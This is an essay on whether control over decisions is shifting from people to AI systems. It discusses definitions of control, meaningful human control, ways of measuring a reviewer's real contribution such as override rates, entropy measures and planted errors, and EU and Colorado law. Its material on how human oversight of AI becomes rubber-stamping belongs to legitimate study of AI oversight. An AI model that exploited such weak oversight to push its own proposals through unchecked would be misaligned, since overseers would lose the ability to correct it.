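# Human and machine control over the future: whether the line is blurring, and how AI speeds up human decisions

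## The claim and what it means to be in control

Decision support is software that informs, ranks or proposes while a person formally decides. Examples include a navigation app that suggests a route, a program that scores loan applicants for a bank clerk, and one that drafts a letter for an official to sign. Older decision-support software mostly calculated and sorted. Current AI systems also gather the facts, list the options and write an answer with reasons, often within seconds. A person then approves, edits or rejects it. Some writers conclude that control over the future is gradually passing from people to machines, and that it is becoming hard to say which is in charge.

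In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy said, "In many ways we have already surrendered control to machines." The article is a set of interviews for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Yampolskiy's examples were power plants, traffic lights and stock trading, where he said machines make more than 85% of trades (the article gives no source for the figure). He said people hand over control because they are too slow for ultrafast events and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. He was fairly relaxed about this, as long as machines decide as people would with enough data and time. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that he could not quite see what losing control would mean, since people build the machines and so, in some sense, delegate every decision the machines make.

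Yampolskiy and Greene do not really contradict each other, because "control is passing to machines" bundles together four statements:

- AI mediates more decisions. Mediation means that AI shapes what the person deciding sees, which options come up or how they rank.
- Decisions get faster. Either latency falls (the time from the moment a question arises to the moment someone commits to an answer) or throughput rises (the number of decisions in a given time).
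- Effective control moves from people to machines. Effective control is the ability to set goals and reliably bring outcomes into line with them, whoever has the recognised right to decide.
- The long-term future turns out differently as a result.

Machine mediation, faster decisions, loss of control and permanent loss of control need not occur together. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may take longer to decide than she would have alone. An office can speed up without software by abolishing a countersignature. A driver who accepts an app's detour gets more mediation and a quicker decision, and still arrives where she wanted to go. Machines might also take over some class of decisions with no lasting effect, if people could easily take it back the next year.

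*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. In one of its examples, AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court system. The judges can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, yet the software that produced the forgeries has gained no power over verdicts. Mediation and speed are easy to measure, but they can't be used as evidence that control has moved until control is defined.

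### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) applies "human in the loop" broadly, to any automated process in which an operator supervises, handles exceptions and does maintenance. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, but a person can stop or change what it does. With humans out of the loop, nobody can step in before the decision takes effect, though people may have set the system up and may inspect the results later.

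If a person in the loop does nothing, no decision goes out, whereas if a person on the loop does nothing, the decision goes out anyway. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives a causal definition along these lines. A person is on the loop if the process, left to itself, always produces a decision, and there is some possible course of events in which the person's intervention prevents, modifies or overrides it. The paper also counts merely confirming an otherwise autonomous process as corrective, which makes approval buttons hard to classify. Formally, nothing happens until the clerk presses the button, but the process may already have produced the entire content of the decision, so it takes some care to measure who decided.

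In *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though the lender accepts or rejects the customer.

### Setting goals and getting them

Much of the writing on loss of control over AI does not define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Nor can anyone control travelling faster than light, which is impossible, or winning an honest lottery, which is possible but not reliable. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so "keep this office between 18 and 22 degrees" counts. What is plausible or reliable depends on context. A computer engineer might want equipment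 to run within its limits 95% of the time, while a traveller only wants to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

The paper calls whoever sets a goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach that goal a system. The two can overlap. The United States government set itself the goal of putting a man on the Moon and was also part of the system that got him there, which included up to 400,000 workers at its height. An entity can be a person, a firm, a state or a loose community such as mathematicians. It can also be an AI if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, and consciousness is not part of the definition.

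They state the definition formally. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of the goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It is in control without qualification if every pair of goal and system it adopts gives "yes". An entity can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even if the second is a sub-goal of the first.

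An entity can pass the unqualified version by lowering its goals. An agency that stops caring whether its decisions are right, and aims only for an empty in-tray, will always pass. Chin and colleagues address this by saying that when a lower goal no longer serves a higher one, the entity has lost control over the higher one. But this only works if one can say what the higher goal was before the machine started delivering something else. That matters a good deal for AI that proposes goals as well as means.

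An entity must meet four conditions to be in control. The first is that it can set goals and change them. A traveller who finds the road to the airport blocked can switch to another route or a later flight, and each change to a small goal protects a larger one. If the traveller refuses to give up the planned route, they lose the flight and then the holiday. The paper arranges goals in a hierarchy. Operational goals, such as taking a particular road, are at the bottom, followed by tactical goals, strategic goals and finally ideals, which are the values that give the other goals their point. Bad decisions usually show up quickly at the operational level but can look fine for years at the strategic level.

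The entity's system also needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, each feeding the next. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Any stage can fail while the others work. A party that relies on a poll from before a scandal has failed at sensing. A driver who sees ice and keeps his speed has sensed the danger but decided badly. A doctor who chooses the right antibiotic but gets it to the patient too late has failed at intervention. Decision-support software takes over much of the sensing and part of the deciding, and leaves the intervention (the signature, the prescription, the trigger) to a person. Someone can therefore carry out every intervention in a loop while the sensing and deciding happen elsewhere.

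Control also requires capacity, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A system needs enough responses to deal with whatever disturbs it, and those responses must be strong and fast enough. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter is too weak for a blizzard, a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is too slow to regulate it, and an air defence that can shoot down any one missile may be helpless against a thousand at once. Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in operation. A heater that its owner has capped to save fuel has more intrinsic than effective variety. Effective variety is what has to match the disturbances, and this applies to human oversight too. An official with the right to overturn any proposal has plenty of intrinsic variety, but if time pressure or habit keeps her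 from ever using that right, her effective variety is close to zero.

Last, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. The paper's running example is a delivery company and its truck drivers. The company sets routes, schedules and bonuses, but it leaves the driving to the drivers and relies on them to pursue goals that serve its own. If it pays a bonus for barcodes scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. Tighter rules would reduce that risk but leave honest drivers with fewer ways round a closed road. Alignment and capacity often trade off in this way with any capable assistant, human or not.

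### Who is in control, and of what

On this account, control is always relative to someone and to a level of goal. When a driver steals a company's truck, the company loses control of it to the driver. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost his ship and his life, but passengers who survived still reached America, though late and without their luggage. We therefore can't say whether humans are in control without specifying which humans and which of their goals.

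Greene had the same idea in Conn's interviews. Someone who operates a walking robot does not choose the angle of every step, and does not mind, provided the steps never conflict with a higher-level command. Greene worried about open-ended work. An employer who tells a person to solve a problem leaves a great deal unsaid, such as not to break the law or spend all the company's money. With a flexible machine, he asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Footsteps are easier to delegate because they involve only the lowest level of the hierarchy, while a request to "sort this out" involves several levels at once.

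The hierarchy becomes unclear at the top. No institution sets humanity's goals, which emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Some writers object that humanity never controlled its future and so has no control to lose.

### Meaningful human control

An older account starts from responsibility. In the 2010s, campaigners and governments began to demand that autonomous weapons remain under "meaningful human control", mostly without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person whose whole job is to push a button when a light goes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control.

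Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this mechanism to include machines and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

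Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different, so a good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence of tracking. For example, an image classifier might separate wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It tracks the wrong property, and would mislabel a husky standing in snow.

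Tracing requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. An organisation full of competent people can fail this requirement. In the authors' example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, which they regard as the commanders' business. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together the two groups have the required understanding, but no single person has all of it. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

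Neither condition requires a human to act at the last moment. A commander can keep control over a weapon she releases and then leaves alone if she understands it and uses it only where it will behave as she intends. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good behaviour either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both, which is why she is guilty.

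The reasons a system should track also come in levels. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) lists them for a car: moral (respect the rules), strategic (go home), tactical (overtake) and operational (steer). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a related distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the act, such as the intention to send this draft or schedule this meeting, and distal reasons, which are further from it. Its main point is that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. For example, an assistant might book every meeting exactly as asked and leave its user with a schedule she would never have chosen for the month.

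*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the 2018 account is unclear on whether meaningful control comes in degrees. The 2018 account presents tracking and tracing as conditions that a system either meets or fails, but it also says that one may need to set a threshold for how reliable the response has to be, and a threshold only makes sense on a scale. Anyone who says that control is gradually being lost has to read the account as allowing degrees of control.

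The two theories lead to different conclusions in some cases. Suppose a city runs its traffic lights with software that nobody on its staff or at the supplier understands, and traffic flows exactly as the council wants. The council reliably gets what it aims for, so it is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. But tracing fails because nobody understands the software, so on the 2018 account the lights are not under meaningful human control. Suppose instead that a commander fully understands and answers for a defensive system, but the enemy overwhelms it. Tracking and tracing may both hold, yet she has lost control of what she was trying to protect. The goal-based definition better fits the claim that the future is passing out of human hands, because that claim concerns who gets the outcomes they aim for. Tracking and tracing are still useful as an early warning, since a council that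 does not understand its traffic lights is in control only until conditions change.

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or veto a decision. It is usually easy to find, since a law, a contract or an organisation chart names the holder. Finding who has effective control means working out whose instructions would change the outcome if they were different, and that may not be the person with formal authority.

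A minister who signs what her officials draft has complete formal authority, yet she may change almost nothing in the papers that reach her. Her low rate of corrections doesn't show who is in control. If the drafts follow a policy she chose, and would have been different under a different policy, then her goals are producing the outcomes and the officials are her system. But the officials have effective control if they would have sent the same drafts to any minister of any party. One way to tell the difference is to change the minister's mind about something and see whether the drafts change.

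A pilot on autopilot has given up the operational goals, the small corrections of heading and height, but kept the tactical ones, since she can enter a new altitude or switch the autopilot off. The airline chose the destination. This is ordinary delegation. The collision-avoidance system that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss is a harder case, because the standing policy is to defer to it in a split-second emergency. The pilot keeps formal authority because she can override it, but she has little time to form her own judgment. They argue that her responsibility starts earlier, and that before she enters such a working environment she should check, or have others check for her, that it will let her do what she ought to do. People may generally have to control very fast decisions this way, by making the real choice well beforehand.

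A thermostat makes more heating decisions in one winter than its owner makes in a lifetime. It senses, decides and intervenes without human involvement, but it does not control the household, because it does not set the temperature it aims for. Counting who makes the most decisions is therefore a poor way to find out who is in control. This comparison is reassuring only while the machine resembles a thermostat. An AI system that works out its own sub-goals to carry out a loose instruction is already doing some of what Chin and colleagues attribute only to entities.

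Formal authority without effective control can be useful to an organisation. *Society-in-the-Loop* identifies two functions for the human in the loop: to spot and correct misbehaviour, and to be accountable when something goes wrong. A reviewer with no time to check anything can still be held accountable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that the overseer whom European law requires for high-risk AI may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that the overseer could not realistically have prevented.

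### What "blurring" can mean

People who say that the line between human and machine control is blurring may have any of three situations in mind.

A person and a machine can share control without making it unclear who is in control. In one arrangement that *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines, authority over a partly automated car passes between driver and machine, depending on whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. Both steer over the whole journey, but at any given moment it is clear which one is steering.

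It may also be unclear who has control. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler with a slogan that many Koreans read as mocking the democracy movement. According to press accounts collected by Chin and colleagues, a generative AI tool had allegedly supplied the slogan when someone asked for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, some signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without any approval. The chief executive lost his job. Although several people had formal authority, it is still hard to say who chose the words. Better records might have settled the matter, so this kind of blurring can result from poor record-keeping as much as from the use of AI.

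Control may also differ from level to level. People may be firmly in charge of each small step but less and less in charge of where the steps lead, or the reverse. Two observers may then agree on every detail of how an office uses AI and still disagree about who is in control, because one is looking at single cases and the other at what the office achieves in a year. This is the most interesting of the three possibilities for the long-term future, and records of individual approvals will not show it.

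### A benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office has ten officers, who each work 420 minutes a day. An officer takes 35 minutes to read a claim, check it against the rules and decide it, so each officer decides 12 claims a day and the office decides 120.

The officers have formal authority over single claims, and their operational goal is to decide each one correctly. The manager's tactical goal is to keep up with incoming claims. The strategic goal, which ranks above both, is to get the money to the people legally entitled to it. Parliament set that goal, and nobody in the office can change it. The office's capacity, in Ashby's sense, is 120 claims a day. If 150 arrive every day, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 600 after twenty working days, or five full days of work. The office has then lost control over the tactical goal, although each officer still has complete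 control over the claim on her desk.

*AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, which its developers validated on a synthetic population. The model scores households and builds a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits on behalf of public authorities as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them. *AllotNet* does not treat that oversight as a guarantee.

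The rule against machine rejection protects claimants less than it seems to when officers can't get to every claim. If the invented office lets software rank its 150 daily claims, and the officers always work from the top, the 30 at the bottom wait. If the software ranks the same sort of claimant low every day, those people may wait for months without any person or machine having rejected them. The officers would still decide each claim they reach, spending 35 minutes on it without seeing a proposed decision, but the software's ranking would determine which claims they reach.

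## Who decided when a person approves a machine's proposal

Suppose the benefits office now buys software that proposes a decision on every claim. An officer opens a file, sees the word "reject", looks through the documents and confirms. She has formal authority, so formally the decision is hers. Researchers have several ways to estimate how much she contributed, and courts and regulators have their own tests. Nearly all of these methods and tests run into the same difficulty, which is that an officer who checks a correct proposal produces the same result as one who confirms it without reading the file.

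### The counterfactual test

One approach is to ask whether the officer would still have rejected the claim if the software had recommended approval, and whether a colleague given the same proposal would have rejected it too. If the outcome changes with the proposal but not with the officer, the software decided the claim, and if the reverse is true, the officer did. Sometimes the outcome depends on both. If it depends on neither, the claim was so clear that anyone would have decided it the same way, and there is little point in asking who decided it.

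An officer can't decide the same claim for the first time twice, so in practice the test needs many cases. The office could show 100 old files to two comparable groups of officers, one group seeing "approve" on every file and the other "reject". Suppose the first group approves 80 files and the second approves 30. If no officer goes against the software merely because it is software, 30 files are approved either way, 20 are rejected either way, and the outcome of the other 50 depends on the proposal. That figure is useful to the office, but a claimant can't learn from it whether her file was one of the 50.

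The choice of what to change also matters. An officer with a veto can always alter the outcome by pressing the other button, so a test that varies only her last action will count her as decisive in every case, including those she never read. The "counterfactual pivotality" model of responsibility, described by Douer and Meyer (2018) in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, has this problem when applied to approvals. It gives a person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes, mainly in what other people did, needed for her own choice to decide the result. If a committee of five votes unanimously under majority rule, two others must switch before any one member's vote matters, so each member scores 1/3. In a 3–2 vote, each member of the majority scores 1. The officer with the last word always scores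 1, because *N* is zero. Douer and Meyer object to the model on other grounds. It is deterministic and looks back at one known outcome, whereas someone designing a system wants to know the person's average contribution over many future cases.

The result also depends on which substitute reviewer we imagine. The officer may seem to make no difference when compared with a colleague who learned the job on the same software, but a specialist with a free afternoon might have decided differently.

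Both versions of the test also hold the rules fixed. Parliament could get exactly what it aims for even if no officer ever changed an outcome, so a small human share in individual decisions is weak evidence that people have lost effective control. It does mean that any control people still have must lie with whoever sets the rules and can tell whether the software follows them.

### Weight of advice

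When the decision is a number, psychologists can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Say an officer thinks a claimant needs 40 hours of home care a month. The software recommends 60, and she settles on 55. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that she kept her own estimate, 1 that she adopted the software's, and 0.5 that she chose the midpoint. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) and found that lay people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

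The measure's main limitation outside the laboratory is that it needs an initial estimate. Decision-support software usually displays its proposal as soon as the file opens, so the officer never forms a separate view to record. An office can make her record an estimate first, but that changes what it is measuring, since people who have committed to a number may defend it. This step also takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

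The weight can be misleading when the initial estimate is close to the advice. With an initial estimate of 58, advice of 60 and a final answer of 61, the weight is 1.5, even though the final answer is only one point past the advice. Researchers often cut such values back to 1. If the initial estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Averages can mislead as well. In an office with a mean weight of 0.5, all the officers may compromise, or half may follow the software while the other half ignore it.

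A high weight isn't necessarily a bad sign either. If neither the officer nor the software is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

(variance of the officer's errors) / (variance of the officer's errors + variance of the software's errors).

If the officer's typical error is twice as large as the software's, the variance of her errors is four times as large, and the best weight for the software's advice is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. At 0.75 she relies on the software slightly too little. Weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced her, but how much it should influence her depends on how good it is.

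### Why the override rate misleads

Most decisions in a benefits office are approvals or rejections, and weight of advice is no use for these. The obvious substitute is the override rate, the share of machine proposals that the reviewer changes or rejects. Any office that keeps a log can calculate it. A rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping, and a higher one like independent judgment.

Suppose the software proposes decisions on 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. Two officers each review all the claims and override 20 proposals, an override rate of 2%. The first officer overrides only wrong proposals, so she corrects 20 of the 50 errors and leaves 30 wrong decisions. The second has stopped reading the claims and picks 20 at random. Since one proposal in twenty is wrong, on average he corrects one error and changes 19 correct decisions to wrong ones. He leaves about 68 wrong decisions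 (the 49 errors he missed and the 19 he made), compared with 50 if the office had accepted every proposal.

A change in the override rate over time is also hard to interpret. If the supplier improves the software so that only 20 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, and the first officer still catches 40% of errors, she will override 8. Her rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, though she is as careful as before. The rate could fall by the same amount if she got bored and caught fewer errors. To tell which happened, the office needs to know how many proposals were wrong.

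### What remains uncertain once the machine has spoken

Douer and Meyer tried to put the whole question into one number. They use Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Let *Z* be the action that finally takes effect. On the machine's side there are the measurements it took, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ, its analysis of them, *Y*ₐ, and the action it selected, *Y*ₛ. The human share of responsibility is

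Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before anything is known about the case, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains after learning everything the machine did. Since the model has no other source of noise, the remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The human share is 0 if the machine's output fully predicts the outcome and 1 if the outcome is statistically independent of the machine. When the machine contributes a single classification *Y*, the formula simplifies to H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*).

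It can be worked out for the two officers. Assume that the software recommends approval for 500 claims and rejection for 500, with 25 errors in each group, and that each officer's overrides fall equally on both. Half the final decisions are then approvals, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once the proposal is known, the outcome matches it with probability 0.98 and departs from it with probability 0.02:

H(*Z* | *Y*) = −(0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14

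Dividing by 1 leaves 0.14, so an officer who changes 2% of proposals has a 14% share. But the careful officer and the random one get the same 14%, because entropy depends only on how often they change proposals, not on whether they should have. Three more invented officers show how much the measures can differ.

| Officer | Outcomes that differ from the proposal | Human share, Resp(*Z*) | Wrong decisions left |
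|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 20 wrong proposals | 2% | 0.14 | 30 |
| Overrides 20 proposals at random | 2% | 0.14 | about 68 |
| Confirms everything | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| Reverses everything | 100% | 0 | 950 |
| Never sees the proposals and is right 95% of the time | about 9.5% | 0.45 | about 50 |

The officer who reverses everything scores 0 because his behaviour is perfectly predictable from the software's. The software has no effect on the officer in the last row, so by the counterfactual test she decides every claim. She still scores only 0.45, because she and the software usually arrive at the same correct answer, and the formula can't distinguish agreement from obedience. (The calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent.) Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the person's *unique* contribution, and 0.45 is a reasonable measure of what she adds to what the machine would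 have delivered anyway, but a poor measure of whether the machine influenced her.

Their own example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator makes the final decision. Sensitivity here means how well the operator or the machine can tell the two kinds of object apart. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of responsibility drops below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. When the operator is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, she is almost fully responsible. If they are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor.

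These results assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. Her share falls because she follows the machine's better information, not because she is lazy or rushed. In this model, it will keep falling as machines improve, whatever her formal powers. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile."

The operator relies on the machine less, however, if she and its designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share stays under 10% when they agree, and rises to 40–50% when her threshold for engaging a target is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. So a person whose aims differ from the designers' keeps a real part in the decision even when the machine is much more capable, provided she acts on the difference. This result fits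 better with the idea of control as getting the outcomes one aims for than with any count of who spotted what.

Another of their results is that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share. Both have the same information and choose between the same actions, and only the default differs. But the model leaves out time. If the operator runs out of time, the attack is halted when the human is in the loop and goes ahead when the human is on the loop. The model also assumes that the statistics of the whole system stay constant, which is a strong assumption for an office where staff learn and suppliers update the software. A later demonstration, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), still presents its analysis as an initial step and a proof of concept.

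### Planting known errors

The office can tell the careful officer from the random one by mixing old claims whose correct outcome is beyond dispute into their ordinary work. It attaches wrong proposals to some of these claims and correct proposals to the rest. The share of wrong proposals an officer overrides estimates the share of real errors she catches. The office should also count how many correct proposals she overrides, since an officer who overrode everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In the example, the careful officer would override about 40% of the planted wrong proposals and none of the correct ones, while the random one would override about 2% of each.

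Airports have long used software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. The screener learns after responding that the weapon was not there. Medical researchers similarly give clinicians deliberately wrong advice in some trials.

Measuring one officer's catch rate with planted errors takes months. An officer who catches 20 out of 50 has a measured rate of 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 54%. If one claim in twenty carries a planted error, she must review 1,000 claims to meet 50 of them, which takes 83 working days at the office's original pace of 12 a day. The office can pool the results of its ten officers and have a figure within two weeks, but that figure won't show which of them has stopped reading.

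The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If they are cruder, officers will learn to spot them and the test will overstate how well they catch real errors. If there are many, officers will grow more alert than in ordinary work, where errors are rare. The office has to withdraw every planted case before a payment goes out or stops. It can plant only the kinds of error it already knows how to recognise, so nobody will plant a mistaken reading of the law that the software applies and the whole office shares.

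Within these limits, the method measures whether the reviewer would resist a wrong proposal, which matters for control. It tests what she will actually do (her "effective variety", in Chin and colleagues' terms), whereas a job description lists only what she could do (her "intrinsic variety").

### European law

Legal tests have to settle individual cases, usually before statistics are available. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and they come with safeguards such as the right to contest the decision.

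The word "solely" leaves an easy loophole, since an organisation could hire someone just to press a button. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in joint guidelines of 2018. Under these, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The *SCHUFA* case raised a different problem, because one company ran the machine and another employed the person. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

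The Court of Justice ruled against this view on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

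This is the closest of the European tests to the counterfactual one, because it considers how much the outcome depends on the machine's output even when a person signs the decision. But the Court set no figure for "strongly". A high rate of refusals after poor scores also has the weakness shown in the last row of the table, because a bank that studied every applicant independently would also refuse most people with poor scores if the scores were accurate. Strictly, one would need to know what the bank would have done if the same applicant had received a better score.

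Under *SCHUFA*, the same score may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that follows it, but only information when it goes to a bank that doesn't, so SCHUFA's legal position depends on its customers' habits. A bank that follows the scores has usually chosen its own cut-off and could change it, so it may still have effective control over its lending policy even though the score determines the outcome for a single applicant. That control doesn't help the applicant, whom the ruling protects.

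Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's proposal even when other available evidence points against it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each verifier independently catches 40% of false matches, together they catch 1 − 0.6² = 64%, compared with 40% if the second merely trusts the first.

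These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how to comply with the oversight requirement or who the overseer is supposed to be. That goes too far, because Article 14 lists abilities that the overseer should have. However, the article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a system could provide every means of overriding it to an overseer who never uses them.

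### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's governor signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026, according to Byte Back (2026). From 1 January 2027, the Act applies when a machine's output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. The National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) gives the statutory definition, which requires the output to be "a non-de minimis factor" in the outcome. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor, for instance because it ranks, scores or recommends.

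The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. California's rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) urged Colorado to tighten its threshold for that reason. A genuine human reviewer can take a tool outside California's rules altogether. Colorado's approach is more realistic because it allows for both the reviewer and the machine having influenced the result.

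Influence is hard to prove from outside, so the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026 begin with a presumption. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the outcome. The employer may rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information apart from the machine's output, and had the reasonably necessary time, authority and expertise to do so. The employer may also point to a decision that went against the output.

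In an example given in the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she can't rebut it. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips on this point: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

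Earlier proposals set different conditions. In August the attorney general's office asked for comments on two possible standards. Under one of them, according to the National Law Review, an employer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, which is the same record that weight of advice requires. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the presumption in the October draft arose only if the decision also matched the output. The adopted wording that Staney quotes has no such condition, and a mismatch is now one kind of evidence that could rebut the presumption. The change makes sense because a manager who departs from the recommendation by hiring the second-ranked candidate instead of the first may still have looked at either of them only because of the ranking.

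Treating a mismatch as evidence of independence repeats the mistake of relying on the override rate, because an officer who overrides 20 claims at random could produce 20 mismatches. Testing whether the officer catches planted errors would give far more convincing evidence.

Business groups dislike the presumption for other reasons. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow the October version to the statutory standard. The objection has some merit. A person can see a score without being influenced by it, and a manager who glances at one after making up her mind now has to prove that she had already decided. But the employer is better placed to show what happened than the rejected candidate, who has only a letter, because it has the files, the calendar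 and the manager.

The presumption determines only whether the Act covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. The Act excludes tools that only summarise, organise, translate or draft material for a human reviewer, although a summary that leaves out a candidate's best year can change a decision just as a low score can. The Act would not cover the benefits office either, because the attorney general's department thinks it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The rules were also not final at the end of November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists a formal legal opinion and publication as the remaining steps. A court order also bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a judge rules on any motion by the AI company xAI to block it.

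### The case for procedural tests

Apart from *SCHUFA*, these legal tests mostly examine whether a competent person had the authority, information and time to reach a different answer. Meeting these procedural conditions doesn't prove that the person had effective control. A reviewer may spend 35 minutes on every file and still never depart from the proposal. A procedural check can also find a person in the required place when AI is doing the work. McClune recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost that work because they had used AI to do the grading.

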